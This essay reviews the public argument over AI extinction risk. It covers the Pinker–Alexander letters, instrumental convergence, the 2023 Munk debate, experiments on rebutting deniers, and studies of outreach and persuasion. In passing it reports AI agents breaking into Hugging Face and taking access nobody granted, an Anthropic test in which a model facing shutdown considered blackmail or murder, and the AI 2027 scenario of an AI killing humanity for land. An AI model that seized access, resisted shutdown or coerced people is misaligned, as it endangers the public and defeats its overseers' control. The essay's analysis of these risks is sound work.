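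Alexander can accept all this. He suspects that AI intelligence depends on size and training data much as animal intelligence depends on the number of neurons, but tells Pinker that he need not agree. It is enough that the process that made GPT-6 better than GPT-2 at everything will soon make GPT-7. To show how little the philosophical objection achieves, he cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof which "proves" that no machine could ever be bigger than a human, since a snake is long but not tall and a bubble has a large surface but almost no substance. Although words like "bigger" are vague in close cases, they are clear in extreme ones, such as comparing a cruise ship with a person.

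The spoof answers Pinker's complaint about the word but not his point about knowledge. A machine that beat every human at every test would still not know the result of an experiment that nobody had run. Alexander's most impressive example, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem by an internal OpenAI model, comes from mathematics, which can be done without a laboratory, while developing a new drug or weapon usually requires one. But Alexander's argument doesn't require anything close to the omniscient machine Pinker argues against. A system that learned from experiments faster than people do would be dangerous enough.

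This dispute did narrow. Pinker now concedes that language models became more capable than he had expected, and Alexander no longer asks him to believe that intelligence is a substance. The remaining question is how far progress can go before it has to wait for the physical world. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about this, but they could at least put probabilities on their answers.

### Would a clever machine want power?

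In 2022 Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In his 2026 letter he criticised the paperclip maximiser for the same confusion of intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, humans have both because evolution gave them both, but an engineer can build an intelligent system without giving it a wish to dominate.

Most advocates would agree with that last sentence. They argue that some things are useful for almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease, win at chess or make paperclips will do better if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off. It may therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake, just as a person who doesn't care about money still needs some to travel. The advocates add that training may leave a machine with goals its makers never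 intended.

Pinker's second reply opens with a passage that supports this argument better than his own. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI named Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment". Consensus-1 may be far-fetched, but it kills people to get the land, not out of a lust for domination.

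Instrumental convergence also has weak points. A machine with many aims, including doing as people ask, has less reason to push everyone aside than a machine with a single aim. The paperclip story assumes a system that pursues one goal and nothing else, and Pinker can reasonably ask why anybody would build that. Alexander's side has to show that real training produces something close enough to it. This summer's break-ins are partial evidence that it does, since the agents took access that nobody had granted them. By Christiano's account, though, they did not see humans as obstacles.

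The letters made little difference on this point. Four days after his second reply, Pinker went on Michael Shermer's podcast, where the question was still whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, according to the description of the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). Pinker was asking nearly the same question in 2022. Anyone who already accepts instrumental convergence will think it the wrong question.

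The two men did make progress on a more practical point. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in which the novelist awards points to each side, identifies it as the real difference in their premises. AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, and Pinker regards this as a safeguard against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. Anyone can check which is happening by looking at how much authority companies give their AI agents and how easily they can take it back. If companies have been more reckless than Pinker expected, as he concedes, he has less reason to rely on them to keep control.

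### The record of past predictions

Alexander's main charge against Pinker is that at each stage of the GPT series, Pinker thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. This was the part of the dispute where writing helped Alexander most. Alexander dates the habit to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

His clearest example is from 2022. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who criticises the AI industry, had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums a small child can do. For example, they could not reliably give the total when someone put two trophies on a table and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Alexander was clearly right, since GPT-4 could add two and one and GPT-5 could solve much harder problems.

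Alexander's third example is weaker. In 2023 Pinker remarked that the AIs of the day could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander treats this as the same mistake made a third time. But a person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady improvement, so Pinker was not clearly forecasting that AI would stand still. Someone reading the quotation can notice this and give the criticism a little less weight, but an audience that heard it read aloud, followed by "Really?", probably would not.

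Pinker had already conceded the main point in his first letter, before Alexander set out the list, by admitting that he had underestimated language models. The admission was general and on his own terms, but it was public and under his name. He did not concede the other half of the charge, about personal attacks. Alexander had accused him of either making such attacks or boosting others who made them. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, which leaves open whether he had boosted other people's attacks. A check of his X account could settle that better than either man's memory.

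Pinker also used this method against Alexander. He pointed out that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that the median dates were somewhat later. The criticism is weaker than it looks, because in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of some earlier step. Still, it is fair to hold *AI 2027* to the dates it published.

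Alexander's odds of extinction are harder to check. Pinker collected figures of one in five and one in three, IT之家 gives 20 per cent from a June post by Alexander, and Robbins gives 25 to 30 per cent. In Robbins's account, Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". The criticism has some force, because the estimate isn't based on a run of similar cases, and if humanity survives, that outcome will be compatible with both one in five and one in a thousand. But Pinker also needs some estimate to call the danger exaggerated, and a number at least lets people see how far apart they are. If Alexander puts the risk at one in five, he is alarmed by it but still expects humanity to survive, which the word "doomer" can obscure.

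The two men are closer on what to do. Robbins says they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. She simplifies, because by her own account Alexander sees only two good ways forward, either alignment research that meets the challenge or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. He also wants limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow development. Pinker's proposals focus more on liability and compensation for harm. Legislators routinely deal with differences like these.

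The letters pushed Pinker and Alexander further apart on some subjects. Alexander raised the possibility that AI systems suffer, cited a "pain vector" inside a model and compared people who dismiss that possibility to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Nobody had mentioned this subject in the original challenge, and a moderator would have cut it off, but the letters had no moderator.

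### Pinker and Aaronson in 2022

Pinker had argued about AI in writing before, on friendlier terms. In 2022 he discussed GPT-3 by email with Alexander, Marcus, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Ernest Davis, and Douglas Hofstadter, who has written about minds and machines since the 1970s. Aaronson and Alexander were struck mainly by what the model could do, and the other four by its blunders. Despite his low opinion of GPT-3, Hofstadter said he was terrified of how powerful its successors would become.

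Pinker then wrote up his thoughts and asked whether "either of the Scotts", Alexander or Aaronson, would like to publish them. Aaronson published the essay on his blog, along with his own response and Pinker's reply, and a second round followed in July. The exchange involved no demands, money or vote.

The second round was about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. A blogger at New Savanna sympathised with Pinker in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) and traced his position to his research on regular and irregular verbs. Linguists who study how people come to say "walked" but "went" want to know which mental mechanism produces each form, so a claim about intelligence in general seems to them to leave out the explanation. Aaronson and Alexander were more interested in what the systems would be able to do, whatever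 the mechanism. People with such different interests can debate politely for a long time without either side changing its mind.

The written exchange between Pinker and Aaronson in 2022 was not very successful as a search for truth. Four years later, Pinker put the same argument first in his letter to Alexander and said he had developed it in that exchange. The question about the trophies remained open until GPT-4 settled it. But the exchange put Pinker's guess on record, so Alexander could hold him to it in 2026 without relying on anyone's memory. In the same way, 1a3orn could score Hanson and Yudkowsky fifteen years after they had failed to agree.

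Third parties may be easier to persuade than opponents. Hanania wrote that his conversations with Pinker and Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". He had just published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence, so his views were already close to theirs, but he could also change his mind without losing a debate.

### Does Pinker owe anyone a debate?

Shapira and Wright spent three and a half minutes of their episode on this question and another four on Pinker and instrumental convergence, which suggests that instrumental convergence was the topic they most wanted him to address. Neither is neutral, because Shapira runs a debate show and Wright devotes a chapter of his AI book, *The God Test*, to Pinker.

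The case for a duty to debate rests on Pinker's influence. When a professor with his readership tells the public that a danger is preposterous, many people stop thinking about it, and if he is wrong, they suffer along with everyone else. He surely owes those people an answer to his critics, but it is less clear that he owes it in whatever form a critic prefers. He has written two long replies, and well before the quarrel with Alexander he discussed the subject on a Future of Life Institute podcast with Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who takes the risk seriously. Russell explained instrumental convergence to him there and urged him to set out in a journal why he was not worried.

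That conversation matters because it was live, with an informed opponent, and had neither a motion nor a vote. Pinker objects mostly to the contest. His objections hardly apply to a format like Yudkowsky and Irving's, where the speakers first look for their largest disagreement, or to a long discussion with a transcript. His appearance on Shermer's podcast supports the same point but is more awkward for him, because he was evidently content to explain his views aloud, with no time to check facts, to a host who gave the episode a title favoring Pinker's side. He would therefore find it harder to refuse an unhurried conversation with Alexander than to refuse a stage debate.

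Another argument for speaking in person is that short clips of a recorded conversation might reach more of the people who saw Pinker's posts. Alexander complained about Pinker's contributions to "the mass discourse", meaning short posts that people read in seconds, and few of those readers will spend an hour with *Quillette*. Robbins, who did, has her Ayn Rand conclude that the public sees a frightened man and a calm man and has little idea what they are quarrelling about. Clips of the two men talking could easily leave viewers with the same impression.

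## What live debates do to audiences and debaters

The Munk Debate, held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, was one of the few live debates about extinction from AI to measure its effect on the audience. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", and the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton, so the audience could not decide by siding with the better-qualified team.

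Rudyard Griffiths, who moderates most of the series, gave each speaker six minutes to open and a short turn to rebut. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far away but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Tegmark described how weapons had progressed from sticks to bombs and asked for humility about what comes next. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible, but he expected engineers to build it docile and put the danger on a par with an asteroid strike. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was nowhere near, called the fears ungrounded speculation, and warned that they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

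### What a three-point swing means

Before the Munk debate on AI, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of −3 per cent, which implies final support of about 64 per cent, and a win for the side against the motion. The size of the swing is uncertain because other figures differ. A screen in the hall briefly showed 61 to 39, a swing of −6, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported that the winners gained 4 points.

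The swing between two audience votes is the net change in support, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing. Suppose 1,000 people voted both times. Support would have fallen from 670 to 640, which could happen if 30 people left the majority and nobody joined it, or if 130 left and 100 joined. In the second case, 230 people, almost a quarter of the audience, changed sides.

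The rule for choosing a winner also favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters. If a share *p* of the audience begins in favour and the same fraction *s* of each camp switches, support afterwards is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*, which equals *p* − *s*(2*p* − 1). With *p* at 0.67 and *s* at 0.09, support drops to 0.64. So if each team had persuaded 9 per cent of the people who came in disagreeing with it, the advocates would have lost by the same three points.

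The organisers asked the audience to vote by email but did not publish how many people replied, and at least one person who attended could not get the voting page to load. If 400 listeners chosen at random had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by nearly five points in either direction. The real replies came from people who cared enough to vote after going home, which adds a bias that nobody can calculate.

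Even an accurate count would not show how the debate changed the audience's views. The audience was self-selected, which is one of Pinker's complaints about such votes, and the organisers had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home, heard only one side, or read the same arguments in print. Without that comparison, a shift might come from the arguments, the speakers' manner, or the ordinary tendency to drift towards fifty-fifty after hearing clever people disagree. Nobody tested whether the audience understood the subject better at the end.

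Three points is a small swing for the series. The median is 6 points across the 33 Munk debates with a recorded swing since 2008, and two debates had swings of 28. Pinker and Matt Ridley won their 2015 debate with a swing of 2. The counts are sometimes wrong. In 2018 the organisers announced that Steve Bannon had swayed the hall towards populism, then corrected this the next day to no change. The fairest reading of the 2023 vote is that about two-thirds of a self-selected audience took the threat seriously both before and after the debate.

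### Why Bengio and Tegmark did not gain ground

Some advocates considered that a defeat. One of them, who had expected an easy win, skipped to the end of the video, saw the result and wrote a post-mortem. In the discussion that followed, he argued that if you tell people their building is on fire and a few more of them then decide to stay inside, you have lost.

His explanation begins with the teams. Bengio and Tegmark held nearly identical views, whereas LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other about whether superhuman AI was coming. That disagreement may have helped LeCun and Mitchell, because her flat dismissal made LeCun, who granted that the technology would be powerful, look like a reasonable moderate, which appeals to undecided listeners. The writer suggested that advocates also send a mixed pair next time, perhaps Bengio with Yudkowsky. One reader thought Yudkowsky would be a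 terrible choice and proposed Stuart Russell.

He also thought the advocates' arguments were harder to follow. Almost anyone can understand the claim that people have always feared new technology, or that the press exaggerates. To follow the case for AI risk, a listener has to grasp in a few minutes why a machine might resist being switched off. He wanted the advocates to explain that idea at the start, predict the familiar replies, and say why they don't apply. One reader objected to calling the other side's arguments rules of thumb, because Tegmark's history of weapons was a rule of thumb too.

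That reader, a sceptic about AI doom, gave a different account. He rated Bengio the best of the four because he was calm, stressed his own uncertainty and concentrated on malicious people misusing AI. He rated Tegmark the worst because Tegmark kept asking his opponents for their probabilities, which is normal among effective altruists but irritates outsiders, and used "alignment" and "safety" in senses that a newcomer would not recognise. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, hosts of the machine learning podcast MLST, also criticised Tegmark, complaining in *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* that he never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would kill everyone.

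These are the impressions of a few viewers. The complaint about the missing mechanism deserves the most attention, because the sceptical reader also accused Tegmark of unsupported speculation. It is also the hardest to fix. Bengio and Tegmark had twelve minutes between them for their opening statements, and describing one detailed route to extinction encourages the audience to look for flaws in it.

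### One motion, several questions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who also sides with the advocates, focused less on who won than on where the speakers talked past each other. He found that they kept replacing the debate's official question with another one.

Sometimes the debaters disagreed about whether to count future solutions when judging the threat. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, and the advocates said that people had to admit the threat in order to solve it. Byrnes compared this to a city where fires rarely spread from block to block, but only because there are fire brigades and building codes, so a person could describe the same city as safe or dangerous.

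More often they argued about dates. The motion did not mention a year or a type of AI, yet all four speakers spent time on whether language models would soon lead to dangerous systems. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat. He also blamed his own side, because Bengio came close to conceding that the risk matters only if it arrives within twenty years.

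The speakers also moved from whether the risk was real to what should be done about it. Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a big problem but does not want Prohibition back. Similarly, he considers extinction from AI a very big problem but was weakly against the ban on large training runs that some advocates wanted. A listener who feared heavy regulation could easily have voted against the motion while believing it. Finally, Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from bias and misinformation. Byrnes replied that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, though one of his readers objected that public attention is limited and that choosing where to direct it matters a great deal. Whoever is right, Mitchell's argument concerns priorities, and a danger can be real without being a good use of public attention.

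Byrnes then tried to identify the beliefs that, if changed, would change the conclusion. LeCun had published an outline of how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes has technical reasons for thinking that this design would produce a machine with its own aims, and he thought LeCun would give up most of his other arguments if he accepted those reasons. Mitchell's view depended on being nearly certain that such machines were more than thirty years away. Byrnes, who shared her doubts about language models, answered that thirty years earlier people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory.

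Neither belief got a proper hearing at the debate, which is a stronger criticism of the event than the swing. This criticism applies less to debates about a specific policy, such as the one between Tegmark and Dean Ball in 2025. The event did put some claims on record. One listener credited LeCun with an "audacious concrete prediction" that language models would soon be obsolete, but they were still the basis of the strongest systems in late 2026.

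### Does it help to turn up?

Psychologists have tested a related question, whether a scientist should appear beside someone who rejects established science. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch of the University of Erfurt ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants heard or read a discussion in which a "Mr Miller" insisted that a vaccine must be 100 per cent safe. They were randomly assigned to a version in which nobody answered him, a scientist gave facts about the vaccine's safety record, the scientist identified his tactic as demanding the impossible because no medical product can be 100 per cent safe, or the scientist did both. Participants reported their attitude and their intention to be vaccinated before and afterwards.

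The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Answering reduced the damage by about half a standard deviation, 0.49 for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions. The typical person who heard an answer had more favourable attitudes and intentions than roughly 70 per cent of those who did not. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's trick worked about equally well, and doing both had no detectable extra benefit. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that answering backfired, even among people who distrusted vaccines. Those people seemed to benefit most, though Schmid and Betsch had not designed the experiments to test this and called it only suggestive.

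A scientist's reply limited the damage, but in most of the experiments the audience still ended up less favourable to vaccination than before. The researchers concluded that refusing an invitation is the better choice if it would cause the organisers to cancel the event, although people often cite this work as proof that scientists should always accept.

Journalists can also change how a debate is set up. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, nearly all of them German university students, a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease, with either three scientists facing three deniers or five facing one. Outnumbering the denier made no reliable difference, even when all the scientists spoke. A short text shown beforehand, explaining that equal airtime can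 make weak evidence look strong, helped slightly. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* suggests that rudeness matters less than one might expect. European guidance from the World Health Organization nonetheless advises against giving a vocal denier centre stage, according to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*.

All of this assumes we know who the denier is. Vaccine researchers agree that vaccines work, so the experiments count any shift away from that view as harm. On AI, an advocate could call LeCun the denier, LeCun could say the same of Tegmark, and each could cite distinguished colleagues who agree. Warning the audience about false balance would then be propaganda for one side. The advice to expose rhetorical tricks has a similar problem, because a real expert can be wrong without using tricks.

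The finding that speakers persuade audiences less when someone answers them does carry over, because it doesn't depend on who is right. It favours taking part when the event will go ahead anyway. If a critic declines a podcast and the host then invites an advocate alone, the audience hears only one side. Pinker's refusal to meet Alexander on stage was different, because no stage debate took place. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, so they don't show what anyone believed a month later.

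### Election debates and creationists

Election debates offer much larger samples. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries since 1952, with 253,000 observations. Each respondent gave a voting intention before the election and reported the actual vote afterwards. Between 17 and 29 per cent of voters made up their minds in the last two months, so debates could have influenced many of them. Le Pennec and Pons compared people interviewed just before and just after each of 56 televised debates, and found that those interviewed afterwards were no more likely to state an intention that matched their eventual vote. They suggested that the steady flow of information from the media, activists and other citizens matters more.

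That is discouraging for anyone planning to change public opinion with a single debate, but the comparison with AI debates is imperfect. By the time candidates debate on television, most voters know the parties and have heard the arguments for months. Someone watching a debate about superintelligence may be hearing the case for the first time, and first hearings probably move people more. On the other hand, presidential debates attract tens of millions of viewers while AI debates mostly attract thousands, and voters' policy preferences, which are closer to what AI advocates hope to change, stayed remarkably stable throughout the campaigns.

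Biologists have argued longest about whether to debate their critics. From the 1970s the American creationist Duane Gish toured universities and debated professors of biology, often before audiences that churches had bussed in. He made so many claims in the time available that no opponent could answer more than a few. Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education, called this method the "Gish gallop". A false claim takes ten seconds to make and may take five minutes to correct, so a time limit favours the debater who cares less about accuracy. Scott told scientists to avoid that format, but she did not object to a narrow exchange on a few agreed topics, where each claim gets an answer before the next one starts.

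The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave a different reason for refusing. When Richard Dawkins asked his advice about an invitation to debate creationists, Gould told him not to accept. He said creationists benefit from appearing on a platform with a real scientist even if they lose, because it makes the public think there is something to debate.

The television presenter Bill Nye ignored such advice in February 2014 and debated Ken Ham at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. Many viewers thought Nye won. When asked what would change their minds, Nye said evidence, and Ham said nobody would ever convince him that the word of God was untrue. Within weeks, Ham announced that he had the funding to begin building a replica of Noah's ark and credited the debate with helping to attract support.

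Critics who think extinction from AI is science fiction can argue, as Gould did about creationists, that sharing a stage with a "doomer" makes the idea respectable. The analogy with creationism was weak in 2023 and has grown weaker. Gould had nearly every biologist on his side, whereas critics of AI risk have to explain why Hinton and Bengio disagree with them, and one more debate adds little respectability to a subject that senators already discuss. Advocates who would like to treat their critics as creationists also have to explain why other experts disagree with them. Scott's objection applies to AI much better than Gould's, because a speaker on either side can list ten worries, or ten reasons not to worry, faster than anyone can examine one.

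### Putting disagreement to work

Several groups have tried to have opponents confront each other without the features of live debate that reward performance. The most systematic attempt came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In spring 2023 it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept. Eleven were concerned about AI and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The other eleven, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions, put it at 0.12 per cent. For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. A crux was useful only if it would be answered by 2030.

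Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the gap was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to take the exercise seriously. The groups disagreed because the sceptics expected the world to change more slowly. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

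The organisers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so they cannot represent experts in general, and superforecasters have no track record on questions about 2100. But the exercise measured the disagreement and traced it to people's expectations about the pace of change, which the Munk vote could not do. Eight weeks of reading and argument left both groups about where they had started, so an evening on stage is unlikely to convert a well-informed speaker, and the listeners it does move are likely to be those who had thought least about the subject.

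A statement of common ground requires less. *AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, appeared in the same month of 2025 as *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two soon became the standard opposing accounts of the future. Later that year Asterisk published a joint text by writers from both camps, including Daniel Kokotajlo from the *AI 2027* side and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, from the other. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and that alignment was unsolved. They also agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, that companies should be open about what they build, and that a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI research would be bad. Both camps accepted that AI able to match people across the board might not arrive this decade.

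No audience voted, so the text provides no evidence about persuasion. It is useful to legislators, who can adopt the agreed measures without first deciding who is right about the future. But it has a drawback that debates don't, because people who draft a list of agreements tend to choose wording that each of them can interpret differently. For example, "at least as important as the internet" could describe either a useful tool or the end of the human era.

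The Rootclaim debate was decided by judges instead of an audience. Rootclaim, an Israeli company founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies formal probability to disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and offered to bet $100,000 on this against anyone who would debate it. Peter Miller, a programmer with no post in virology, accepted. The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training, paid them, exchanged written evidence, and argued over video in three sessions totaling more than a dozen hours. Early in 2024 both judges decided separately, with written reasons, that the virus had more likely passed to people from animals, and Miller collected the money.

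This format meets several objections to stage debates. The judges could ask questions, check sources between sessions and take weeks to decide, and the size of the stake gave both sides a reason to prepare. A gallop would not have worked against opponents with hours to reply. But the two sides still disagreed afterward. Wilf rejected the verdict, argued that the judges had handled the probabilities badly, and still favored the laboratory explanation. There were also only two judges, and a different pair might have disagreed.

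A Rootclaim-style contest on AI would have to choose its question carefully. Debaters can argue about the origin of a virus from samples, maps and dates because it is in the past, but they would have no such record for whether AI will kill everyone. Judges could still rule on narrower questions, such as whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 show that present training methods produce systems that seek access for its own sake, or whether companies could have stopped them with ordinary security.

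One-to-one conversations have no audience. Jeffrey Ladish and the researcher Eli Tyre offered 30- to 60-minute conversations to people who had used ChatGPT and had heard some of the arguments for AI risk but did not accept them. The two would briefly explain why they were worried, then follow whatever seemed most relevant. One sceptic who took up the offer wrote in *AI Safety* that the format was great, because Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and wanted to hear which of their many premises sounded implausible. Much of the call was about whether AI systems could coordinate with one another far better than people do. The sceptic agreed with most of their description of present-day AI and left with a reading list, but remained a sceptic.

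This is a single case, and the sceptic volunteered. The best-known experiment showing that conversations can change minds is about a different subject. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to talk to voters in Miami for about ten minutes each, asking them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. A control group talked about recycling instead. Among the 501 voters the researchers followed, those asked to recall being judged were less prejudiced against transgender people than the control group, and the difference was still there three months later. Neither the Munk vote nor the vaccine experiments measured anything that long afterwards. But Broockman and Kalla's canvassers asked people to reconsider a feeling by drawing on their own memories, and almost nobody has a memory relevant to superintelligence.

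Ladish and Tyre's sceptic said the arguments for existential risk seemed mostly philosophical, with few questions that evidence could answer in advance. Having done almost no thinking about the philosophy, the sceptic thought it sensible to ask what the experts agreed on. A patient conversation can clear up a misunderstanding or find the premise that someone doubts, but it cannot supply an expert consensus that does not exist.

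## Which warnings reach, persuade and mobilise the public

The Munk debate filled one concert hall, but campaigners who want to reach millions need videos, articles and news coverage. It is hard to tell what these achieve, because people can hear a warning without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users called chatbots at least somewhat helpful, so the fear had not turned many users against them.

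### Being heard

ControlAI's figures show that its paid work with other creators drew far more views than its own videos. The SciShow episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and its paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. Each had roughly 200 times as many views as all of ControlAI's own videos together. The Future of Life Institute has also paid for 30 projects that make videos and other content about AI safety.

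A video's title can matter as much as its channel. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown considered blackmail. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Nobody knows how many of those viewers now think that AI could kill everyone.

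Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) tries to estimate what this kind of attention costs. (GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.) Abramovitch and Chen multiply a video's views by its length and the average share watched, then divide by the video's cost. For example, if a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and the average viewer watches a third of it, it gets about 333,000 minutes of attention. If it cost $5,000, that is about 67 minutes per dollar. They then multiply the result by three weights, for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the donor agrees with that message.

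On this measure, good AI safety channels provided 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would provide about 24, even with its figure tripled because the audience is American. But the weights are guesses, and they change the results a lot. Abramovitch and Chen gave the audience of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, three times the weight of the audience of a more popular animation channel. One creator on the list replied that his short videos, which had a published score of 18, scored 389 by his own count of views and costs. Abramovitch accepted that some data were wrong but defended the cost figures.

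Miles has a high weight because, when Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, everyone mentioned him first, although his view counts are unremarkable. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Three people are too few to generalise from, but their answers are evidence that the videos led to action, which viewing minutes don't measure.

The public can also miss stories that absorb people in the field. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious told focus groups that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

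### Changing a belief

People readily say that a text has worried them. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans each to read one of four short texts, which took about three minutes on average. One reported that experts were worried, one explained why a machine might take its goals literally and seek resources, one offered an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21 per cent much more concerned. About 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

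Wilson concluded that outreach is "highly tractable", but his study's design cannot support that. He had no comparison group, and he asked people how the text had changed their opinions instead of measuring those opinions before and after. Someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives. He also cites a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 as evidence that the reading had a moderate effect, but that statistic measures how much the results differed between the four texts. The story about losing control did best and the text about literal goals did worst, but if all four had been equally persuasive, differences at least as large as those he found would still have appeared about 18% of the time.

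A survey at Harvard came closer to measuring a change. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk there about his book, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

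| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if people are swayed more by hearing an argument for the first time than by hearing it again. The experts' figure comes from only two people. Newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates after the hour-long lecture.

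Kestin and Soares acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. People chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or higher. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which pushes estimates up. Some may have felt they ought to report more worry. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who left unimpressed would be among them. Soares had an interviewer but no opponent. When the advocates faced opponents at the Munk debate, the audience vote moved three points against them.

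The largest experiments so far tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, as critics such as Melanie Mitchell and Merve Hickok have complained. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

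The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, a small effect of about 7 per cent of the scale's length. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

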